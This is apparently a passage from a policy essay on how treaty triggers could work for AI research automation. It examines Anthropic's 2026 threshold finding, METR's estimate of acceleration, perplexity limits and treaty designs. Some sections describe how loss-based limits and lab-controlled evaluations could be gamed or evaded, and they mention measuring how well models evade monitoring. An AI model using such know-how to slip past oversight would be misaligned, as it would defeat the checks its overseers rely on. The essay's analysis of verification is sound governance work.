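| League of Nations, Article 16 | Self-judging after 1921 | Each member judged whether another had gone to war in breach of the Covenant |
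| Moon Agreement, Article 11(5) | Self-judging in effect | The text names nobody to decide when mining is about to become feasible |
| NATO, Article 5 | Mostly self-judging | Allies agree together that an attack has occurred, but each takes the action it "deems necessary" |
| Iran snapback | Self-judging for the accuser | A participant only had to believe that Iran was in serious breach |
| EU, Article 42(7) | Reviewable in wording only | The EU's court generally has no jurisdiction over defence policy |
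| Early Notification Convention | Reviewable in wording, rarely in practice | The state that has the accident judges first, and over thirty parties opted out of the courts |
| GATT, Article XXI | Split | A panel can test whether an emergency exists, but the state judges necessity |
| International Health Regulations | Split | WHO's Director-General declares the emergency, and governments choose most of their response |
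| Chemical challenge inspection | Mostly reviewable | The accuser's suspicion starts the process, but 31 of 41 Council members can stop it |
| Oil-sharing agreement | Mostly reviewable | The IEA's staff compare the loss with a fixed percentage, and members can review the finding |
| World Bank pandemic insurance | Reviewable | An outside firm checked the figures against set conditions |
| Gun-calibre limit of 1936 | Reviewable by anyone | Every government could see whether Japan had agreed by the deadline |

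Some triggers, such as a request for help after a nuclear accident, require no judgment, so they fall outside this scale. A company that decides for itself whether its AI has reached a threshold would go near the top of the table.

The judging state's interests also matter. Under snapback, the accuser was the judge and wanted the sanctions back, so the main risk was a false alarm. The Early Notification Convention leaves the judgment to the government that would have to admit to an accident, and the main risk is that it won't report one.

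### Do powerful states accept only self-judging triggers?

Powerful states often resist outside judgment of their treaty obligations. Of the five recognised nuclear powers, only Britain accepted court jurisdiction under the Early Notification Convention. When the United States accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, it excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States". The steel rulings also suggest that a powerful state may agree to outside review and then ignore the result.

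But an earlier dispute over steel ended differently. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed duties under the WTO's rules on safeguards, which are temporary protections against a surge of imports. WTO panels can fully review such measures. The United States lost its appeal in November 2003, and Bush removed the duties the next month. The ruling was not the only cause, since the European Union had threatened to retaliate against goods from politically important states and Bush said the duties had already achieved their purpose. But it gave the EU a legal right to retaliate and gave Bush a deadline.

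The United States also accepted the oil-sharing formula in 1974, even though it could not block the measures alone. In 1947, the American delegates, who represented the strongest economy in the world, voted for review because they worried more about other countries' excuses than about their own freedom.

Powerful states have accepted outside judges when the costs were mainly economic and they expected the rule to restrain others too, but they have resisted much more when a finding might limit their military choices or expose their secrets.

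### Are self-judging triggers worthless?

For seven decades, governments largely decided for themselves when they could invoke Article XXI, but they seldom abused it. The 2019 panel observed that most past invocations of the emergency provision concerned armed conflict or acute international crises. One exception came in 1975, when Sweden restricted shoe imports on the ground that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Other governments were openly sceptical, and Sweden lifted most of the restrictions in 1977 without any ruling. Governments probably held back partly because any weak claim would give their trading partners an excuse to make one too.

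This restraint is weak evidence about dormant obligations, though. To escape a trade rule, a state has to invoke the exception publicly, and others can then criticise its reasons. But it can avoid a dormant obligation by saying nothing, as whoever released the ruthenium did in 2017, which leaves others no claim to call implausible.

The mutual defence clauses are a better comparison, since they impose duties and leave much of the judgement to the states that owe them. The clauses worked in 2001 and 2015, when the allies wanted to help and could choose how much to do. A self-judging trigger can therefore help coordinate willing states, but it is unlikely to bind a state that expects to lose by admitting the event has occurred.

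### Designs between the extremes

A treaty can leave the decision to the state but require written reasons. The Djibouti case shows that a court can enforce this requirement even where it can barely review the decision itself. For a dormant obligation, the treaty should require reasons for inaction too. Upland might have to certify every day of the flood season that no emergency exists and attach the gauge reading. Failing to certify would itself be a breach. Lowland could later compare the certificates with the instrument's records, which would make a lie easier to prove but would not stop a flood.

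Another option is a fact-finder with no power to give orders. Article 33 of the UN Watercourses Convention lets either side of a dispute demand an impartial commission if six months of negotiation have failed. Each state nominates one member, and those members choose a chair from a third country. If a state refuses to nominate anyone, the UN Secretary-General can appoint a single commissioner, so the refusal does not block the inquiry. The states must provide information and admit the commission to their territory, but they only have to consider its report in good faith. Investigators of the ruthenium cloud had no such right of access. Six months is far too long to wait during a flood, however, so the procedure is better suited to establishing what happened than to activating an urgent duty.

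Under split judgment, a third party finds the facts and the state chooses its response. Article XXI, as the 2019 panel read it, and a WHO emergency declaration are both examples. Governments can accept an outside finding more easily if it does not dictate their response. But a finding under Article XXI gives the state more freedom. When a finding instead activates a dormant obligation, letting the state choose its response could reduce the duty to almost nothing.

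The treaty can prevent this by setting a minimum result. Suppose that once an independent hydrologist declares the flood, Upland may hold water behind the dam, divert it into a canal or flood its own empty fields. If the treaty requires Upland to lower the river at Lowland's border by half a metre, using any combination of these measures, Upland can still choose its methods and Lowland is protected. A list of permitted measures without a required result would be weaker. In 1935, for example, the League's members chose sanctions from a list and left out oil.

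A state could also remain the sole judge but have to compensate others when it uses that power. In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed that a country harmed by another's security measure should bring a "non-violation" claim, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). The country would seek compensation because a lawful measure had upset the balance of benefits that the parties negotiated. The security section of the 2026 American paper does not mention this remedy, and the blog post raises the question of whether the Trump administration still supports it. Compensation would discourage false claims without requiring a panel to examine secrets. It suits trade because economists can estimate the value of lost exports, but the harm from a failure to warn would be much harder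 to estimate.

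## AI research automation as a triggering event

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to decide whether its research had crossed a threshold it had defined in advance. The decision is the best real test so far of an AI research milestone as a trigger, although no treaty was involved.

The threshold is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It is reached if a model could replace Anthropic's research staff, or if progress accelerates enough. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of the second test in force since July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing research, rather than to more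 computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic watches for the triggering event, decides whether it has occurred, and can also change how that event is defined. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

### From "not yet" to "met"

In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also admitted that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read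 both versions. It calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in the documentation for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two later statements. In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. On 10 November it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.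 It had not observed current models meeting the threshold.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other where the company's research is heading. But if a treaty duty began when "AI doubles the pace of AI research", a government that wanted to avoid it could have cited the first document, and its rival the second.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

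METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

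Its main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score for each model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the statistical method, which puts models and tests on a common scale so that analysts can compare models scored on different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a breakpoint and one after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A result of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

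METR estimated 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that they were confident the change was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models. METR guessed that AI caused about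 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than it would have liked.

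### One body of evidence and a trigger set at 2

If a treaty duty had been set to begin once a laboratory was progressing twice as fast as before, the evidence from autumn 2026 could have supported either the claim that the duty had begun or the claim that it had not.

| Reading of the evidence | Pace against the baseline | Is the trigger met? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | No |
| The 95% interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 | Unclear |
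| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Unclear |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | No |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | Borderline |
| Anthropic's expectation on 10 November | At least 2 | Yes |

The treaty would therefore need to specify a burden of proof as well as a number, because drafters who thought they had agreed on "twice as fast" could still have very different estimates in mind. If the confidence interval kept its present proportions, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 for the whole interval to lie above 2, but only about 1.4 for the interval to include 2, and the duty could begin at either point.

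Attributing the increase to AI causes a similar problem. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the baseline, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would bring the pace to only about 1.7. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to bring it to 2. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which is sensible, since the 80% is a guess. But a government that disliked the duty would have good reason to insist on subtracting the share not caused by AI.

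### Limits based on prediction error

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure that does not require anyone to work out what caused the progress. Perplexity is an equivalent way of expressing pretraining loss, which measures a model's error on text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal, which also calls for using perplexity to inform shared safety standards.

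Developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. This commitment shares three features with a dormant obligation: a measurable event, a duty to stop, and a condition that ends the duty. Loss, from which perplexity is calculated, is also a practical measure because, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has remained useful while many other tests have become obsolete.

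Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If states had agreed in early 2026 on a threshold 0.05 below the current loss, the old trend would have suggested that they had more than two years to prepare, but on the new trend they would have had about four months.

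Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. A laboratory could also change its figures by adjusting how it trains or tests a model. Finally, a limit on loss would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

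Two of Kaplan's comparisons, reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), illustrate the main drawback:

- Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.
- OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, lower than the 0.902 of its o3 model, yet it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

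Laboratories also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves. A common limit therefore cannot yet be a single number. Developers could also evade a limit deliberately. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be misleadingly high. The paper still considers a limit on loss better than nothing and suggests it could work alongside other measures.

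A capability index captures the gains from reinforcement learning, but its results depend on which tests it includes. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall ability, of how well models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. That would be harder to game than loss alone, but the parties would have to decide whether the duty activates when one measure crosses its threshold or only when all of them do. The World Bank's pandemic insurance required several conditions to be met at once, and it paid out late.

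### Copying the nuclear and health triggers

A treaty modelled on the Early Notification Convention or the International Health Regulations, with an AI research milestone in place of the accident or the outbreak, would probably work badly. Research automation is gradual, leaves no trace abroad, is visible first to the party the duty would bind, can be recognised only by comparison with a baseline, and may come to light too late. Each of these claims faces a serious objection, and some hold up better than others.

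Gradualness is the weakest of the five. AI did not take over Anthropic's research on any single day. In an essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic reports that the amount of code merged per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

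Rivers also rise gradually, and epidemics begin with a few cases, but Upland and Lowland can still choose seven metres, and WHO's Director-General can still pick a day to declare an emergency. AI is harder because Anthropic's trigger, like METR's estimate, concerns a rate. One gauge reading gives a river's height, while a change in the pace of research only becomes clear after several new models. METR had a year of data after the breakpoint, and the interval around its estimate still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A treaty could instead use a level, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes, but somebody would then have to define and count the tasks.

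### What can outsiders see?

Neighbouring countries can detect a reactor accident from radioactive material in their air, but they have no similar way to detect that a research programme has sped up. However, advanced AI needs enormous computing facilities, which are hard to hide. They occupy large buildings, use a great deal of electricity and give off heat, so satellites can find them and foreign governments can estimate their capacity.

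This is a good reply if the duty depends on computing power but a poor one if it depends on automation, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Foreign analysts could have measured every new building correctly and still missed the change. Monitoring facilities would be more useful for checking compliance afterwards, for example with a ban on very large training runs.

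Released models provide better evidence because anyone can test them, but laboratories use their models internally first, so outsiders get this evidence later. Evidence from released models alone is also easier to explain away. Mowshowitz notes that an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once METR included recent unreleased models, and argues that the public models alone could have suggested one sudden jump instead of a lasting increase in pace.

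### Evaluators inside the laboratory

The laboratory will normally know that the event has occurred before anyone else does, including its own government. This makes the problem worse than for disease, where doctors and journalists outside the state's control often see the first cases. METR found that Anthropic's public report in August 2026 understated the acceleration happening at the time.

The best objection is that independent evaluators can work inside laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving evaluators access similar to employees'. METR's record suggests that such evaluators can do real checking. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic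 had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the danger from the company's models of 15 July to be low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Outside evaluators therefore weaken the claim that only the laboratory can know, but the laboratory still controls the assessment. Anthropic invited METR, could decline METR's requests for data, and decided which evidence the public would see. In this respect the assessment is closer to an OPCW technical assistance visit, which a government requests on its own territory, than to a challenge inspection. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. People within one country may accept that compromise,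 but a treaty would require a foreign government to slow its own laboratories because of evidence that a Californian nonprofit had seen and could not share.

Another objection is that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, just before a planned share sale, when it might have preferred to stay silent. American law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may have encouraged Anthropic to be candid, and a treaty could build on such rules. But the announcement did not oblige any government to act, so it is little evidence of how openly a laboratory would report a milestone if doing so meant stopping its most valuable work.

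### Twice as fast as what?

METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The baseline matters because Anthropic may have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. As with oil supplies, a small error is enough to change the answer. If the earlier pace was 5% slower than METR's figure, the ratio is 2.0 rather than 1.9.

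Even the idea that AI capabilities used to improve at a single pace is an assumption. Epoch AI, a research group, lists seven shapes that analysts could fit to the trend in capabilities, including a straight line, a line with one bend and an exponential curve. On an exponential curve the pace rises continuously, so there is no period of normal progress to use as a baseline.

Drafters can settle some of this in advance. The Montreal Protocol used 1986 consumption as its baseline, and the parties did not need to renegotiate it each time they tightened a limit. An AI agreement could likewise fix the period, the formula and the list of tests.

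However, a test loses its value once models can pass nearly all of it, whereas a tonne of CFCs remains the same measure. If the parties froze the list of tests, scores could level off just as research accelerated. If they replaced old tests with harder ones, whoever chose the replacements could influence the ratio. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) already finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A fixed baseline would prevent some opportunistic arguments, but an expert body that the parties trust would have to maintain the measure.

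### Finding out too late

METR thinks the models of 15 July may already have crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic announced its finding almost four months late. At twice the old pace, about eight months' worth of earlier progress would fit into that delay. An outbreak also grows while officials deliberate, but AI that speeds up research can help build a successor that speeds it up further. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent more acceleration.

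Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubled pace would itself be a late sign of automation:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, it has to grow by the square of the desired speedup, or by four to nine times.
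3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the necessary increase may be about ten times.

Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain, and the model is deliberately simple. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The second step still matters for treaty design, even if the exact numbers are wrong. Where experiments limit progress, AI can multiply researchers' work several times over before the overall pace doubles. A duty meant to begin early in that process would need a trigger set well below a twofold speedup.

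A trigger can rely on forecasts, so a duty does not have to start late when the event is observed late. The Early Notification Convention covers an accident that "may result" in a release abroad, and Anthropic's policy covers progress that the company expects. The policy's wording let Anthropic declare the threshold met before it judged that any current model had met it.

But forecasts of AI research have been poor. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. A panel of well-informed experts could therefore have left the duty inactive in good faith. A lower standard of proof would have activated it sooner, but more false alarms would burden laboratories, and their governments could easily dispute a prediction that no inspector could yet confirm.

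## Treaty designs that could work for AI milestones

A treaty on AI research would probably fail if it copied the whole trigger from a nuclear or health treaty, but it could borrow single features from several treaties. Governments have only begun to consider this. Leaders and ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission have called for an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The President of the Republic of Finland published the call on 21 September 2026. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya but neither the United States nor China. Crossing a threshold would oblige states only to meet, as under NATO's Article 4. The call does not specify the thresholds or who would decide that AI had crossed them.

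### Monitoring before any duty binds

The test-ban network could start operating before the ban was in force because explosions send signals across borders, so states could host stations without opening their weapons sites. Only some evidence of faster AI research can be gathered from outside in this way, because most of it stays inside companies. States also have a reason to start monitoring AI early that did not apply to the test ban, because measuring acceleration requires a baseline, and nobody can reconstruct one later if companies kept no records.

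Monitoring could begin with reports from developers. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes that developers send the US government confidential reports each quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and report any material change within four business days. IFP, a Washington think tank, lists useful figures, such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review the AI's work, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its released ones. American and Chinese rules already overlap a little. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, New York gives companies about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and China also requires rapid reporting. But these rules could miss a gradual acceleration in AI research, because it may never produce an incident.

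The main obstacle is secrecy, because a detailed record of how one laboratory sped up could help its rivals do the same, whereas a seismograph reading won't help anyone build a bomb. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) would accept that risk. They want American and Chinese inspectors to work inside each other's laboratories, with read-only access to messages, code and computing logs, and argue that spies can already steal most of these secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants independent checks that don't expose trade secrets, but acknowledges that the methods are at an early stage. Inspectors could probably see enough under Choussat and Khoja's plan, but a government that tolerates some espionage may still refuse to let foreign inspectors in.

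In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support this kind of preparatory work. They wanted an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, something like the test ban's Preparatory Commission, and did not call for an immediate limit.

### Reversing the default

Snapback could restore sanctions by default because they were already written in full. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes duties that states could also write in advance. They would agree on warning signs, including rapid growth in how much research AI does autonomously, and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appear. Negotiators could list those steps now, but would have to update the list as methods change.

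It also helped snapback that the main burden fell on Iran, a country with no vote. An AI limit would fall mainly on the United States and China. A voting rule can formally overrule them, but either could ignore the result. A state that is behind could also abuse the rule, because a general pause would hurt the leader more and give the lagging state time to catch up.

A reversed default could still help when both governments would accept a limit but neither wants to propose it first, or when they can't agree on the evidence in time.

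### Expert review and split judgment

The Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews led to binding cuts because the measure was stable, industry found substitutes, and the main governments wanted to act. AI lacks a stable measure, and an adjustment takes at least a year, which would be too slow.

Researchers have suggested faster versions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals to review limits on computing power every year or even every couple of months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would let the head of a technical body change key limits in an emergency. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the change would last up to thirty days unless an Executive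 Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This would be much faster than Montreal, but each of the two governments would have a veto.

States accepted the risk of being outvoted on refrigerants, but they would probably refuse it on AI, because many governments think AI will affect military strength. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This is a reason to doubt that they would accept any limit on AI, however well negotiators design the review.

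Under split judgment, outside experts could measure the acceleration, as METR did at Anthropic, but they couldn't decide for a government how much uncertainty to tolerate. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgments about acceptable uncertainty, as an essay in War on the Rocks points out. An AI treaty should therefore leave the estimate and its range to experts and specify in advance how certain they must be before the duty begins.

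Scholefield and colleagues divide the work differently in their own proposal, a conditional treaty with three steps:

1. If a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, auditors examine it during development.
2. Government AI safety institutes decide whether the model poses an unacceptable risk.
3. If it does, states must ensure that its development pauses.

The first step relies on something inspectors can count, but the second leaves a political decision to technical agencies. Tests of dangerous abilities make that decision harder because, according to an argument Scholefield and colleagues cite, a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. They also acknowledge that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. China would then have to trust an American institute's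 findings about American models, and the United States would have to trust a Chinese institute's findings about Chinese models.

### Contracts signed in advance

Companies must sign WHO's influenza contracts before they receive virus samples. For AI, the equivalent of the samples is computing chips. As MIRI notes, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. These companies could require buyers to admit assessors, and could stop deliveries to a laboratory that ignored a limit.

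Wagman (2026) describes a precedent for this kind of pressure in an earlier essay on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. These standards changed how banks and governments behaved without a long treaty ratification, because enough of them took part to make evasion costly.

But a laboratory that already owns its chips can keep working after deliveries stop. A contract with a company does not bind its government, as India's restrictions on vaccine exports showed. China would also probably regard an American-led power to cut off chips as another export control. Advance contracts could help two willing governments control their own companies, but they are unlikely to persuade a government that opposes the agreement.

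### Graded alerts

Little evidence from practice supports graded alerts. States rejected a middle level below WHO's emergency declaration, and the oil-sharing agreement's 7% and 12% steps have never taken effect for the group. The argument for graded alerts is the same as for having only a warning at six metres in the flood treaty. A false alarm does little harm, so officials have less reason to wait. Graded alerts suit AI because its progress is gradual. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposed early-warning thresholds for AI in 2024, alongside firmer red lines.

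Governments may stop at the first stage, where they can meet, exchange data and tell voters that they have responded. An alert might also encourage laboratories to rush work that they expect a later stage to restrict. The more demanding stage therefore has to begin without another negotiation.

### A clause with two signals

This invented clause combines several of these features. Assessors work inside every large laboratory in the member states, which include the United States and China. Each quarter, they use a method the states approved beforehand to estimate how fast each laboratory is progressing compared with a fixed earlier period.

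| Question | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| What event counts? | A laboratory progresses at least 1.5 times as fast as before | A laboratory progresses at least twice as fast as before |
| Who observes it? | The assessors | The assessors |
| Who decides? | The assessors, when their central estimate reaches 1.5 | The assessors, when they see at least a one-in-three chance that the pace has reached 2 |
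| What if nobody decides? | A missing estimate counts as a signal | Limits begin after 30 days unless two-thirds of the states vote to lift them |
| What duty follows, and how does it end? | States meet within 14 days, then share data monthly until the estimate stays below 1.5 for two quarters | Every large laboratory halves the computing power that AI agents use for AI research, and only people may start large training runs; the limits end after six months unless the states extend them |

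The limits apply to every large laboratory because rivals could otherwise overtake the one that had sped up. Each laboratory chooses which projects to cut. IFP suggests moving resources freed in this way to safety research or to serving customers, which would make a false alarm less harmful. Choussat and Khoja think inspectors could check limits of this kind by auditing the jobs that use the most computing power, and could also stop AI systems from starting training runs.

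### A measured speed-up of 1.9

METR's estimate of 1.9 would clearly activate the first signal. States would meet, and the Chinese government would see data that outsiders currently don't.

The effect of the second signal depends on the standard of proof. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes the likely values around 1.9, the chance that the true pace was at least 2 is roughly 40%. That exceeds the clause's threshold of one in three, so the limits would begin after 30 days unless the states voted to lift them. If the clause instead required the assessors to think a doubling more likely than not, nothing further would happen.

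A one-in-three standard suits states that consider a missed acceleration twice as harmful as an unnecessary limit. At that probability, the two errors have equal expected harm, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. States that worry more about lost progress would want a higher standard.

The choice of method could matter even more than the standard. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would not trigger even the first signal. Approving the method in advance stops governments from choosing whichever figure suits them, but the approved method could still be wrong. The limits would also have to cover training runs already under way. Otherwise, a laboratory could start a huge run in the 30 days before the limits begin.

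### A state that refuses access

Suppose a member state expels the assessors. The missing estimate counts as a first signal, so the other states meet within 14 days. In case the government has a genuine security problem, the clause gives it 30 days to restore access or provide equivalent evidence. If it does neither, the clause presumes that the second signal has occurred, and the state can disprove this only by readmitting the assessors. Under the nuclear accident convention, by contrast, a government that stays silent leaves others to prove that something happened.

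But a state that has expelled the assessors is unlikely to obey the limits. Under the presumption, other governments would know how to treat the refusal, as they did with North Korea's in 1993, but they could not force the state to comply. Those governments could not hold back their own laboratories for long while a rival continued, so the clause would have to release them after perhaps 60 days, and the race would resume.

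Stopping chip deliveries might make refusal less attractive. The Netherlands, whose prime minister signed the leaders' call, is home to ASML, so pressure could come from outside Washington and Beijing too. Choussat and Khoja also consider sabotaging chip suppliers and launching cyberattacks on training runs, and MIRI's draft allows targeted military action as a last resort. Such threats might deter a small country, but between nuclear powers they would be hard to believe and very dangerous to carry out. The clause therefore works only if each leading government wants to watch its rival more than it wants to keep its own work private.

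### Fixed limits now or triggered limits later

Scher and colleagues propose limits that don't depend on a triggering event. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It also prohibits keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The upper limit on training is strict enough to have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which by their estimate took about four times that many operations to train.

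They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so a trigger may come too late. Once such a model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, which takes more intrusive inspections. A model that can automate AI research is a particular problem because it may find methods that need less computing power, which would weaken any limit on chips. Delay also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold months before announcing it, which would support the worry about late triggers.

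Fixed limits need no baseline and no judgment about what caused an acceleration, but they weaken over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run at the limit after three years could match one that needed 27 times as much computing power when the treaty began. For this reason, they would also restrict research into better methods, but such research is about as hard to see from outside as automation is. The limits are also uncertain, and *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls its own thresholds guesses.

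The philosopher William MacAskill argues for waiting in a January 2026 note for Forethought, a research organisation. Under his proposal, the United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month once an expert panel declared that AI had crossed a threshold. During that month, it would hold a convention on how to govern what followed, which other countries could attend if they verifiably paused too. MacAskill argues that declaring a threshold would give politicians a definite moment to act in an otherwise gradual process. By then they would have clearer evidence and better AI to advise them, and a country more than a month ahead would still be ahead after the pause.

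Waiting also avoids limits that turn out to be unnecessary. IFP noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's tests showed capabilities growing faster while Epoch AI's independent tests did not. IFP thinks automation does not yet justify slowing research, but wants governments to prepare thresholds and responses in case it later does.

This case depends on the trigger still being in the future. Anthropic has already declared that it met its twofold threshold. If states signed a treaty in 2027 with that trigger, its limits might begin on the day it entered into force. Governments would know this, so they would negotiate the treaty as a fixed limit and lose much of the advantage of agreeing in advance. They could choose a fourfold speed-up as the trigger instead, but that would increase the risk of acting too late.

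Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. To work toward it, MIRI suggests that countries start by tracking their own chips and sharing some information, and later give advance notice of major training runs. States could accept those duties as fixed obligations now and attach a trigger only to the limits on research. They would then have monitoring in place before they need it, but would still have to decide how much acceleration to tolerate.

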